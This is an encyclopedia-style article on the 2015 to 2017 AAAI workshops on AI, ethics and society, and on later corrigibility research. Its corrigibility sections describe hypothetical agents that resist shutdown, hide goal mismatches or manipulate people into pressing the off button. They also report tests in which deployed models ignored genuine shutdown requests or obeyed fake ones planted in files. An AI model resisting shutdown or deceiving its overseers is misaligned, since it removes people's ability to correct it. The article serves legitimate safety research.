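# The AAAI workshops on AI, ethics and society, 2015 to 2017

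## The three workshops: organizers, programs and disputes

The AAAI workshops on AI, ethics and society were three one-day research meetings, held in Austin, Texas, on January 25, 2015; in Phoenix, Arizona, on February 13, 2016; and in San Francisco on February 4, 2017. AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society that runs a large annual research conference, also called AAAI. Some speakers worked on machine ethics, which means making a machine's own decisions follow ethical principles. Others studied how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than any that existed then, and a few wrote about jobs or teaching computer science students.

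A workshop at AAAI is a small meeting at the start of the conference, with its own organizers and program. The 2017 conference had 17 workshops, most lasting a single day, and Anderson, Barták and colleagues (2017), in *Reports of the Workshops of the 31st AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, report that each drew 25 to 65 people. AAAI published the papers of most workshops as technical reports in its digital library (WS-15-02, WS-16-02 and WS-17-02 for these three). The ethics workshop in Austin published 14 papers, while the main conference there received 1,991 submissions.

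Public worry about AI had grown in the months before the Austin workshop. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that machines more intelligent than people could threaten human existence, and in December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, with a list of research priorities for making AI "robust and beneficial", and the same month the entrepreneur Elon Musk pledged FLI $10 million for such research. That summer FLI chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million (FLI, *Summer 2015 Newsletter*, 2015). The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, supplied part of the money.

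All this helps explain the interest in the Austin workshop but hardly explains its contents, since most of its papers must predate the open letter. The institute's influence on the program came a year later.

### Austin, 2015

AAAI held the first workshop at the Hyatt Regency Austin, one of 16 that year according to *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series* (2015). It was titled "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics", and the name first included "society" at the Phoenix workshop. The computer science bibliography dblp, in *AAAI Workshop* (2015), lists Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, as sole editor of the papers. Walsh chaired both later workshops, so he probably ran this one too, possibly with a committee.

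The 14 titles in AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* show the range of topics. Four papers belong to machine ethics, one of them with 19 authors. Five deal with the safety of advanced AI, including "Corrigibility", in which Nate Soares and three colleagues studied agents that do not resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for them. Marco Guerini, Fabio Pianesi and Oliviero Stock asked whether a system may lie to a person to persuade them, and Aaron Hunter wrote about agents that keep secrets. Miles Brundage looked at the future of work, education and leisure. Emanuelle Burton, Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei proposed teaching AI ethics through science fiction. The remaining paper, by Jennifer Seitzer, has a title about burning books and fits none of these groups.

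Louise Dennis, a computer scientist, gave a talk in Austin and wrote an account of the day, the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*. By her account, nearly all the talks on ethical dilemmas used a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A train is heading for five people tied to a track, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. Philosophers use the case to ask whether killing by action is worse than letting people die. The speakers in Austin added a computer to the case and asked whether it matters if the machine makes the choice. They also asked whether a machine that only advises may falsely tell the person at the lever that the second track is empty, or flatter them with the thought of becoming a hero. If a person can override the machine, the speakers asked at what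 point that person trusts it so much that they stop judging for themselves.

The sharpest disagreement Dennis described was about whether to separate a robot's ethics from the rest of its decision-making. Dennis and two colleagues had built an ethical layer that filters the options a robot is considering, and had proved that the filter works as its programmer intended. Participants then discussed at length whether this separation could work in more complex situations. Many researchers at the workshop preferred to combine ethical and practical considerations in a single utility function. This is a rule that assigns each outcome a number, which the machine tries to maximize on average. The approach suits methods by which a machine learns its ethics from examples. However, Dennis saw a risk that an agent in training might learn that its human trainer tends to force it into lower-scoring choices,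 which would give it a reason to avoid the trainer. "Corrigibility" was about this problem.

An engineer can check a separate layer on its own, but the layer can only reject options and depends on the robot's predictions of what each option will lead to. A utility function can weigh a small harm against a large benefit, but it has no separate ethical part to inspect. Dennis reported that the audience particularly liked the point that a machine should not only behave ethically but be *known* to do so. That point, if accepted, favors the separate layer, at least for simple robots.

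The program also covered the teaching of ethics, the economics of automation and the ban on autonomous weapons that Human Rights Watch was then advocating.

### Phoenix, 2016

Blai Bonet, Sven Koenig, Benjamin Kuipers, Illah Nourbakhsh, Stuart Russell, Moshe Vardi and Walsh edited the papers of the second workshop, according to dblp's *AAAI Workshop* (2016). Bonet and Koenig had co-chaired the program of the whole AAAI conference in Austin, and Russell is co-author of a standard AI textbook. Some or all of the seven editors may have served on the organizing committee, but the two groups were not identical. In *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*, Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues (2016) thank a committee member who was not an editor, Richard Mallah of FLI.

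The morning had seven talks and six posters. Kuipers spoke on human-like morality for robots, and Joanna Bryson on whether people should design machines to which they would owe moral duties. Jessica Taylor presented quantilizers, a kind of agent meant to be safer than one that always takes the highest-scoring option. Roman Yampolskiy classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous, by accident or by someone's intent. David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman proposed reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, as a framework for ethical decisions. Walsh and Brundage gave the other two talks. AAAI's published volume includes every contribution except Walsh's and Bryson's.

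Mallah organized the afternoon, in which about a dozen recipients of FLI's grants gave short talks on their projects. Conn (2016), in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, an account for the institute, singled out two projects with near-term uses. Fuxin Li explained how changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make recognition software misidentify it. Benjamin Rubinstein showed how small changes to one face can make a system mistake it for someone else's. Within a year of the grants, the institute's own program on technical safety research filled half the day.

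Accounts of who sat on the closing panel conflict. Albrecht and colleagues name Russell, Vincent Conitzer, David Parkes, Percy Liang, Stefano Ermon and Rubinstein. Conn names Conitzer, Ermon and Rubinstein, along with Thomas Dietterich (then AAAI's president), Francesca Rossi, Soares and Yampolskiy. Conn's list is more reliable because it was written four days after the event and appears with a photograph of the panel. The list in Albrecht and colleagues is identical to the one in *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), the tentative schedule that the Future of Life Institute had posted in January.

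The panelists and the audience argued for an hour. One worry was that someone could hack a well-behaved AI system into doing harm. Another was that designers could abuse their own systems. For example, a program that helps voters find the candidate who best serves their needs could secretly favor one candidate. Goldsmith asked from the audience whether an AI should be able to feel pain, which led to a long exchange about whether anyone could or should build such an AI.

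### Walsh's case against a singularity

By Conn's account, the most controversial talk in Phoenix was Walsh's own. A technological singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a process in which a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself becomes more intelligent, then uses the gain to redesign itself again, until it escapes human control. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) adds that the machine's intelligence must grow exponentially and quickly exceed the human level by orders of magnitude. The paper gives six arguments against such runaway growth, though Walsh still expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years.

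One of Walsh's arguments was that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), a point-by-point reply, answered that nobody has run the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decently. That reply is speculative. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites a calculation by Bostrom that gives a better answer: a machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. Humans would find it very hard to control, even if they could understand each of its thoughts. Walsh's example shows only that speed does little for a mind that is too weak to begin with.

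Walsh also saw no reason why the human level should be a tipping point. The usual argument is that only humans can design new intelligence, but this assumes that humans can design a machine good enough to start the process, which is the point in dispute. Yampolskiy replied by citing the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what an idealized general-purpose computer can. This reply seems weak because an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would meet the same standard, so the standard cannot identify the level at which self-improvement takes off.

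Both men thought highly of what Walsh called the "meta-intelligence" argument, that being good at a task is different from being able to make oneself better at it. By 2016 deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had greatly improved speech and image recognition, but none of those systems had improved the deep learning algorithms. People had done that, with effort. Humans, too, find it easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn. Yampolskiy replied that a machine superior to people in every domain would by definition be superior at AI research. That is true, but it does not establish whether large improvements remain to be found, and Yampolskiy conceded that the meta-intelligence argument was probably the strongest of the six objections.

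To illustrate the argument from diminishing returns, suppose a machine's intelligence starts at 1, its first redesign adds 1/2, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, never gets past 2. Yampolskiy pointed out that shrinking gains need not have a ceiling. For example, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows beyond any limit, but so slowly that the machine would need more than 12,000 redesigns to become ten times as intelligent. Unless each redesign also took much less time than the last, its intelligence would grow without limit but there would be no intelligence explosion. A stronger objection to Walsh's argument is Yampolskiy's other suggestion, that a machine may get better at finding improvements as it improves, in which case the gains need not shrink at all.

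The remaining two arguments are that physical laws limit any thinking machine and that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them in every case. Yampolskiy accepted both points but replied that the physical limits may lie too far above the human level to matter, and that a superintelligence need not solve undecidable problems. Walsh had already granted that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit. Such limits would restrict how intelligent machines could eventually become, without determining how quickly they got there.

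Members of the audience objected both during and after Walsh's talk. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, got a laugh by observing that Walsh was arguing that a singularity might not happen and the audience that it might, and that these were "two perfectly consistent viewpoints". He was right that the views were compatible. Yampolskiy described his own conclusions as similar to Walsh's, with more weight on "likely to happen", and Everitt and colleagues found Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive" without claiming that the opposite case was proved. The disagreement also had little practical importance. Tegmark concluded that it is wise to do research and plan ahead, while Walsh ended the talk with concerns about weapons and job losses that do not depend on a singularity.

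By December 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, so skill at tasks has partly carried over to building better AI. This weakens the meta-intelligence argument a good deal, and Walsh's estimate of 30 or 40 years now looks too long. The argument from diminishing returns has held up better. An intelligence explosion depends on whether each generation of systems makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, which is still an open question.

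### What Brundage proposed to measure

In the advance schedule, Brundage, then at Arizona State University, came directly after Walsh. His subject was the lack of any agreed way to settle such disputes. He observed that people who argued about intelligence explosions or automation relied on different pictures of how AI advances and seldom spelled them out. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) set out which quantities a model would need and how they might be connected, but he did not offer a finished model.

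Brundage discussed computer hardware first. Faster chips let the same program perform better, for instance by training a larger neural network on more data, or finish the same job sooner. Better software can spread the work over many machines, and cheap computing lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Brundage cited an earlier study by Katja Grace, which found that in several domains better algorithms contributed about 50 to 100 percent as much to performance as better hardware did.

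Brundage's model accounts for human effort in two ways. Researchers produce the progress, so a forecast needs some measure of their work, such as research years adjusted for quality. People also tune individual systems, and Brundage wanted to count a result as more progress if the system needed little expert help to reach it. His example was a DeepMind program that learned a wide range of Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game.

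A harder problem was how progress in separate fields adds up. One program may handle language well and another vision, but that does not mean anyone can combine them in a single system. Brundage suggested borrowing from psychologists' models of how abilities reinforce one another in human intelligence, while also allowing for cases where combining two abilities makes one of them worse.

This matters for forecasts about jobs because many jobs combine several tasks. A waiter, for example, brings the food and also talks to the customer. Brundage also included the supply of training data, the price of robot parts, and what customers will accept as factors in such forecasts. He wanted to measure how badly a system fails, too, since a company that fears lawsuits may reject a machine that beats people almost every time but occasionally makes a disastrous mistake. Measurements like these could test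 Walsh's claim about diminishing returns.

### San Francisco, 2017

AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017) lists the third workshop's committee as Walsh (chair), Bryson (Bath), Goldsmith (Kentucky), Kuipers (Michigan), and Paula Boddington and Brundage, both by then at Oxford. All but Boddington had contributed to an earlier workshop in the series. She had co-organized a similar meeting in July 2016, the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which FLI helped to fund and where Walsh presented the singularity paper again.

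Walsh did not send a report on the workshop to *AI Magazine*, AAAI's quarterly, so the magazine reprinted a summary from the technical report. According to that summary, invited sessions covered a White House initiative on the future of AI and a New York University meeting on AI ethics, but the posted schedule lists neither session.

The 2017 program has ten contributed talks, with no separate block for FLI's grant recipients. Goldsmith and Burton argued for teaching ethics to people who build AI. Sander Beckers gave "An Argument Against Artificial Intelligence", and Alexandra Coman and three colleagues offered a framework for AI systems that rebel. Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell had a talk on when a machine will let a person turn it off. Shabnam Ozlati and Yampolskiy proposed formal standards for managing AI risk. Several other talks were on machine ethics. The committee chose Milind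 Tambe of the University of Southern California to give the one invited lecture, on uses of AI for social good.

The last hour went to a panel titled "Value Alignment: what and how?". Value alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want or value. Walsh was to chair it, with Conitzer, Russell and Matthias Scheutz as panelists, though the lineup may have changed on the day, as it did for the Phoenix panel. The three panelists approached the question differently. Russell had just argued for machines that stay uncertain about what people want, and Conitzer for frameworks of moral decision-making. Scheutz had co-written the talk immediately before the panel, on whether value alignment would be enough to keep AI systems accountable.

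## Papers on agents that accept correction and shutdown

When programmers find a bug in an ordinary program, they stop the program and change its code. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked in *Corrigibility* whether this would still work on a machine intelligent enough to foresee the change and prevent it.

Suppose a delivery robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers, and its programmers want to replace this with the number it delivers intact. With the new utility, the robot would drive more carefully and deliver fewer parcels. That outcome is worse according to its current utility, so the robot has a reason to prevent the change. This holds even if the robot understands that the programmers meant something else, because it maximizes the utility it has and not the one they intended. It may also have a reason to hide the mismatch from them.

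Under Soares and colleagues' full definition, a corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown, and preferably helps its programmers with both. It does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage, and it stays correctable as it rewrites its own code or builds other agents. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive people, so they rejected the obvious approach of subtracting utility for deception or for blocking the off switch. Under such a penalty, the agent would still gain from deceiving people, and so would search for kinds of deception that the penalty's definition misses.

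### Utility indifference

To make the problem small enough for mathematics, Soares and colleagues considered only a button that shuts the agent down. They set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if those also obey shutdown commands.
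5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes action a₂. Uₙ is the normal utility, which may contain mistakes, and Uₛ is a utility that rewards shutting down. The simplest design applies Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does, but this requires the two scales to match. If the agent expects 10 from normal work and 3 from shutdown, it gains 7 by keeping people away from the button. If it expects 15 from shutdown, it gains 5 by getting someone to press the button, for example by behaving alarmingly.

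Utility indifference removes the difference with a correction term. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had introduced the idea with an AI whose guard sits with a finger on a detonator. The threat alone does not make the AI safe, since it gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives or the guard. The version in "Corrigibility", which Stuart Armstrong co-wrote, is:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

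U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁]

Here o is what the agent observes, and E stands for the average it expects in each case after taking a₁. With the values 10 and 3, f is 7, so a press is worth 3 + 7 = 10, the same as no press. The agent still shuts down after a press, because by then a₁ is in the past and f is the same for every choice of a₂, so only Uₛ differs between the options.

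The formula therefore ensures that the agent shuts down once the button is pressed. Before then, the agent behaves exactly like a normal agent that is certain nobody will press the button, which causes two failures.

One problem concerns the agents it builds. Suppose an agent is writing control software for heavy machinery. Including a halt command takes a little extra work, so Uₙ is 9.9 with the command and 10 without it. Machinery that keeps running after a shutdown is a disaster by Uₛ, which falls from 3 to −100. But the correction term offsets this loss. Without the halt command, f rises to 110, so pressing the shutdown button is worth −100 + 110 = 10. The agent therefore leaves the command out to gain 0.1, and would do so however large the disaster.

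The other failure appears in a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, an average of 5 if it only watches. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the average without a press would be 10, and the correction term would give the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin, so it has an incentive to cause a press. For the same reason, it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads, so it also has an incentive to prevent a press. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

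Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the method. It was also unclear what to ask for instead. An agent should make some effort to stay correctable, but one that put this above everything else might use up valuable resources checking its button repeatedly. Even Uₛ is difficult to write down, since an agent in the middle of a construction job could endanger people nearby by abandoning its machinery at once. Soares and colleagues left the shutdown problem open and suggested that a solution might have to give up utility maximization.

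### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's proposal, on the program in Phoenix, leaves a flawed goal in place but limits how hard the agent pursues it. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that maximizes its winnings on the stock market and might cause a crash because its utility function does not mention crashes. Taylor worked at MIRI, a nonprofit, as did three of the four people who wrote "Corrigibility".

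A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of q. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the trader, and as q shrinks it acts more like a maximizer of expected utility.

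The safety bound follows from how the agent picks. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that remain have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each probability by q to make them add up to 1. Hence Q(a) = D(a)/q for those actions and 0 for all others, except that an action on the borderline may get less than its full share. In every case Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

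Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, and nobody has to know c in advance. Suppose the trader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash that costs $1 billion, an expected harm of $100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 percent chance of causing the crash, and an expected harm of at most $10 million. A maximizer would be certain to cause the crash if that were the most profitable action.

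The bound is useful only if the trusted distribution is safe enough. If the trader had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a crash, the same q would guarantee nothing, since 100 times 1/50 is more than 1. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that a 1 percent chance of a crash per decision becomes about 63 percent over a hundred independent decisions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. MIRI had pointed out that the trusted distribution can make a quantilizer very unlikely to hand over to a maximizer, but the quantilizer still has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers, so the gap that utility indifference left remains.

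In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tried the method on three simulated tasks, each with a score that measured the real aim poorly. Agents that maximized the score gamed it. In video pinball, for example, one kept the ball bouncing indefinitely between two bumpers. Quantilizers trained on recordings of human play served the real aim better than the maximizers in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings only in the task with a simulated hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Most of the safety in these experiments seems to have come from copying people rather than from the ranking.

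### The off-switch game

"Corrigibility" and Taylor's paper both treat the agent's goal as fixed. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the work behind the San Francisco talk on turning machines off, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead modeled a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot treats the human's use of the off switch as evidence about it.

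The robot can take an action at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. A faultless human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

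If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − p, which contributes 6 − 6p, and a bad one goes ahead with probability p, which contributes −4p. Deferring therefore yields 6 − 10p, which beats acting only when p is below 0.4.

When the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot leans toward acting, it defers only to a human whose error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. A more confident robot therefore tolerates less human error. For example, a robot that sees a 95 percent chance of +10 and a 5 percent chance of −10 expects 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10p from deferring to a human who errs with probability p, so it defers only if p is below 5 percent.

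Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human makes no mistakes, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They also thought that robots should sometimes not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers cannot simply make a robot more uncertain to encourage it to defer, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

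The game leaves out sources of information other than the human. If the robot could learn about its goal elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

A more serious gap is that the robot's uncertainty helps only if the possibilities it considers include the correct one. "Corrigibility" had already described a machine that maximizes people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It might want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

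*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017), a reply that appeared at the first AIES conference in 2018, gives a numerical example of this objection. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person wants from what the person does. In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the 1 from the safe action and the 0 it expects from shutting down, so the faulty robot takes the risky action and ignores the command to shut down, whatever the human's orders reveal about θ.

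In 5 percent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 percent of games can add at most 1.9, and the human would do better never to start the robot.

Carey then tried some fixes. If the code forces the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. This works until a faulty robot finds a way around the button. A large reward for shutting down makes every robot shut down, including those without faults, so none of them does any work. A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off, for instance because the button's hardware has another use.

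The theorem applies to robots with a correct model of what people might want, so Carey's objection does not refute it. But people need a shutdown button most when that model is wrong. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on a small module that engineers can verify and that overrides everything else. The robot would have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thought researchers could describe such a system within CIRL, but did not supply a design.

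### Corrigibility in 2025 and 2026

Some later theoretical work aims to remove the agent's interest in staying on. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* proposes agents that prefer one course of events to another only when both are the same length. Such an agent prefers more coins to fewer within a five-move game but has no preference between a five-move game and a two-move one, so it has nothing to gain by preventing an early shutdown.

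Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this training makes agents perform worse. The trained agents choose at random between a short game and a long one, even if the long game offers far more coins. This loss seems hard to avoid, because an agent that would prolong a game to get more coins has the same reason to avoid an early shutdown.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as researchers assume. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, and an agent with any real concern for people would take it into account. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, and Carey's example of a sign error shows how it can fail. Thorstad would reply that someone still has to show that real agents are likely to be so badly mistaken, and the evidence for that is thin.

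*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) returns to the question of how much an agent should sacrifice to stay correctable. It ranks several utilities in strict order, with obedience to commands first, access to the off switch second and the task last, so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss in a higher-ranked utility. This answer is clear, but it raises the old worry that an agent might protect its off switch no matter what else it has to sacrifice.

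In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a panelist in Phoenix, reversed the usual aim by proposing to make shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its second choice. The AI would run inside two nested enclosures, with the off switch between them. The inner enclosure would be weak enough that an AI with any dangerous ability could escape it, reach the switch and turn itself off. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent with such a goal might cause harm to make people shut it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), an earlier version of the idea, argues that this problem is not so serious. Conitzer also worried that the people in charge might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner enclosure and restarting the AI.

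All these designs assume that engineers can choose an agent's preferences, but developers of current AI systems shape them indirectly, through training. Paul Christiano argues that rewarding deference in training could make corrigibility stable, so that small errors correct themselves. Joe Carlsmith examined whether training could instead produce agents that protect their own goals, and left the question open. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), no result has yet settled the matter.

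Developers have meanwhile written rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec of 2025 forbids its models from pursuing self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals of their own. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate human oversight but allows them to disagree openly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) draws a related distinction between a corrigible agent, which defers to people with proper authority, and a submissive one, which follows any instruction. It describes building agents that are corrigible but also refuse misuse as an unsolved problem.

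In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of AI agents at work and gave the models a way to check the sender's signature. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents failed to comply with 0.8 percent of requests in software repair tasks, 1.4 percent in real developers' sessions and 3.6 percent in command-line tasks. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. These tests cover only whether a model stops when asked, and a model that passes might still disable a shutdown switch or build a successor without one.

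The models' stated reasons partly fit the theory. In 12 to 26 percent of the refusals, depending on the setting, the stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi K3 was warned that its budget was nearly used up and ordered to stop, but wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix". In the developers' sessions, about 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. On the command-line tasks, the most common reason was suspicion of the request, but few of the suspicious models used the signature check.

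Without any signature check, Qwen's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5 percent, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 percent. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests, which the agents should have ignored, in files and query results that the agents read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had ignored only 4 percent of the genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro kept both error rates fairly low, ignoring 6.7 percent of the genuine requests and stopping for 5 of the 32 fakes.

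## Papers on giving machines ethical rules and human values

A machine that shuts down on command can still make bad choices before then. Several other papers at the workshops dealt with how machines should make choices. They differ mainly in where the ethics comes from: a programmer's priorities, ethicists' verdicts, answers from the people affected, or stories.

### A filter over a robot's actions

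In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) built a filter that decides when a robot should get in a person's way. A robot moving toward a target should normally avoid bumping into people. But if a person is walking toward a hole in the ground, the robot should block them, because a collision is less bad than a fall. This filter is the ethical layer that Dennis presented in Austin.

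The filter needs a list of the robot's possible actions, a simulator that predicts each one's outcome, and the programmer's priorities. The priorities give each outcome a severity, for example 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, and put people ahead of robots. The filter first keeps only the actions with the lowest severity for people, adding up the scores if several people are at risk. It then narrows these to the actions with the lowest severity for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its target.

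If the person is heading for the hole and the robot drives around, the person scores 10 and the robot 0. If the robot blocks the way, they collide and both score 4. The filter compares the person's scores first and discards the option with the higher one, which is the detour. When the person is in no danger, the detour scores 0 for both, so the filter discards the collision.

Alan Winfield and two colleagues had already tested an earlier version on small robots, with other robots playing the people. The robot prevented the fall every time when there was only one "person". When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent. Such trials cover only the situations that come up, so Dennis and colleagues used model checking, in which software works through every possible run of a program. Model checking requires a finite world, so they replaced the floor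 with a grid of 25 squares. Each of two people on the grid had a 50 percent chance of stepping toward the hole at each turn.

The check confirmed that the robot always reached its target, and that neither person ever fell into the hole if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to them. The second person still fell into the hole 71.9 percent of the time. The robot could not tell that anyone was in danger until somebody moved, so its first move took it to a far corner near its target, which put the hole between it and the second person.

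Dennis and colleagues also checked the filter without modelling a particular environment. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 2¹⁶ (65,536) cases. In all of them, the filter allowed an action that put a person in the hole only if every other action did so too. This proves that the filter applies the programmer's priorities correctly, but not that people near the robot are safe, which also depends on the simulator and on how far ahead the robot looks.

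### Principles learned from ethicists

When duties conflict, it is hard to write down which should take priority. Ethicists often agree about a particular case even though nobody has stated the general rule behind their judgment. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson proposed that a program should find the rule. They held that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

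Their program, GenEth, describes an action by scoring how far it satisfies or violates each of several duties. For example, when a patient puts off taking a medication, a care robot can accept this or tell a nurse. Each action gets two scores, the first for preventing harm and the second for respecting the patient's autonomy. While the delay is harmless, accepting it scores (0, +1) and telling the nurse scores (0, −1). If the ethicists favor accepting, the difference between its scores and the other action's is (0, +2). A few hours later, when the patient will soon be in pain, accepting scores (−1, +1) and telling the nurse scores (+1, −1). If the ethicists now favor telling the nurse, the difference is (+2, −2).

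One rule that fits both verdicts is that an action is better if it prevents more harm, or if it prevents at least as much harm and respects autonomy more. GenEth searches for rules of this form. It starts with a rule that accepts every comparison, then narrows the rule until it rejects exactly the comparisons that the ethicists reject. When two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must name a further duty or use a finer scale to tell them apart.

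Anderson and Anderson had put an early version on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer told the robot when the medication was due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur. The robot adjusted the duty scores as time passed.

To test the learned rules, they proposed an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's answers to dilemmas with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, 60 percent of the questions were cases the program had learned from. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent. The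 test also doesn't cover turning each situation into numbers, which people do beforehand and which may be the hardest part.

The test did not reveal a fault in the rule that GenEth learned from six driving cases. The rule favors any action that better keeps the car in its lane, and also any action that better prevents harm to people, but it doesn't rank the two. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian and the car could steer back. By this rule, steering back is both better and worse than leaving the driver in control. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that so few cases could not cover everything, and one more case would probably repair the rule. The fault is at least easy to find, because the rule is a few lines long and anyone can read it.

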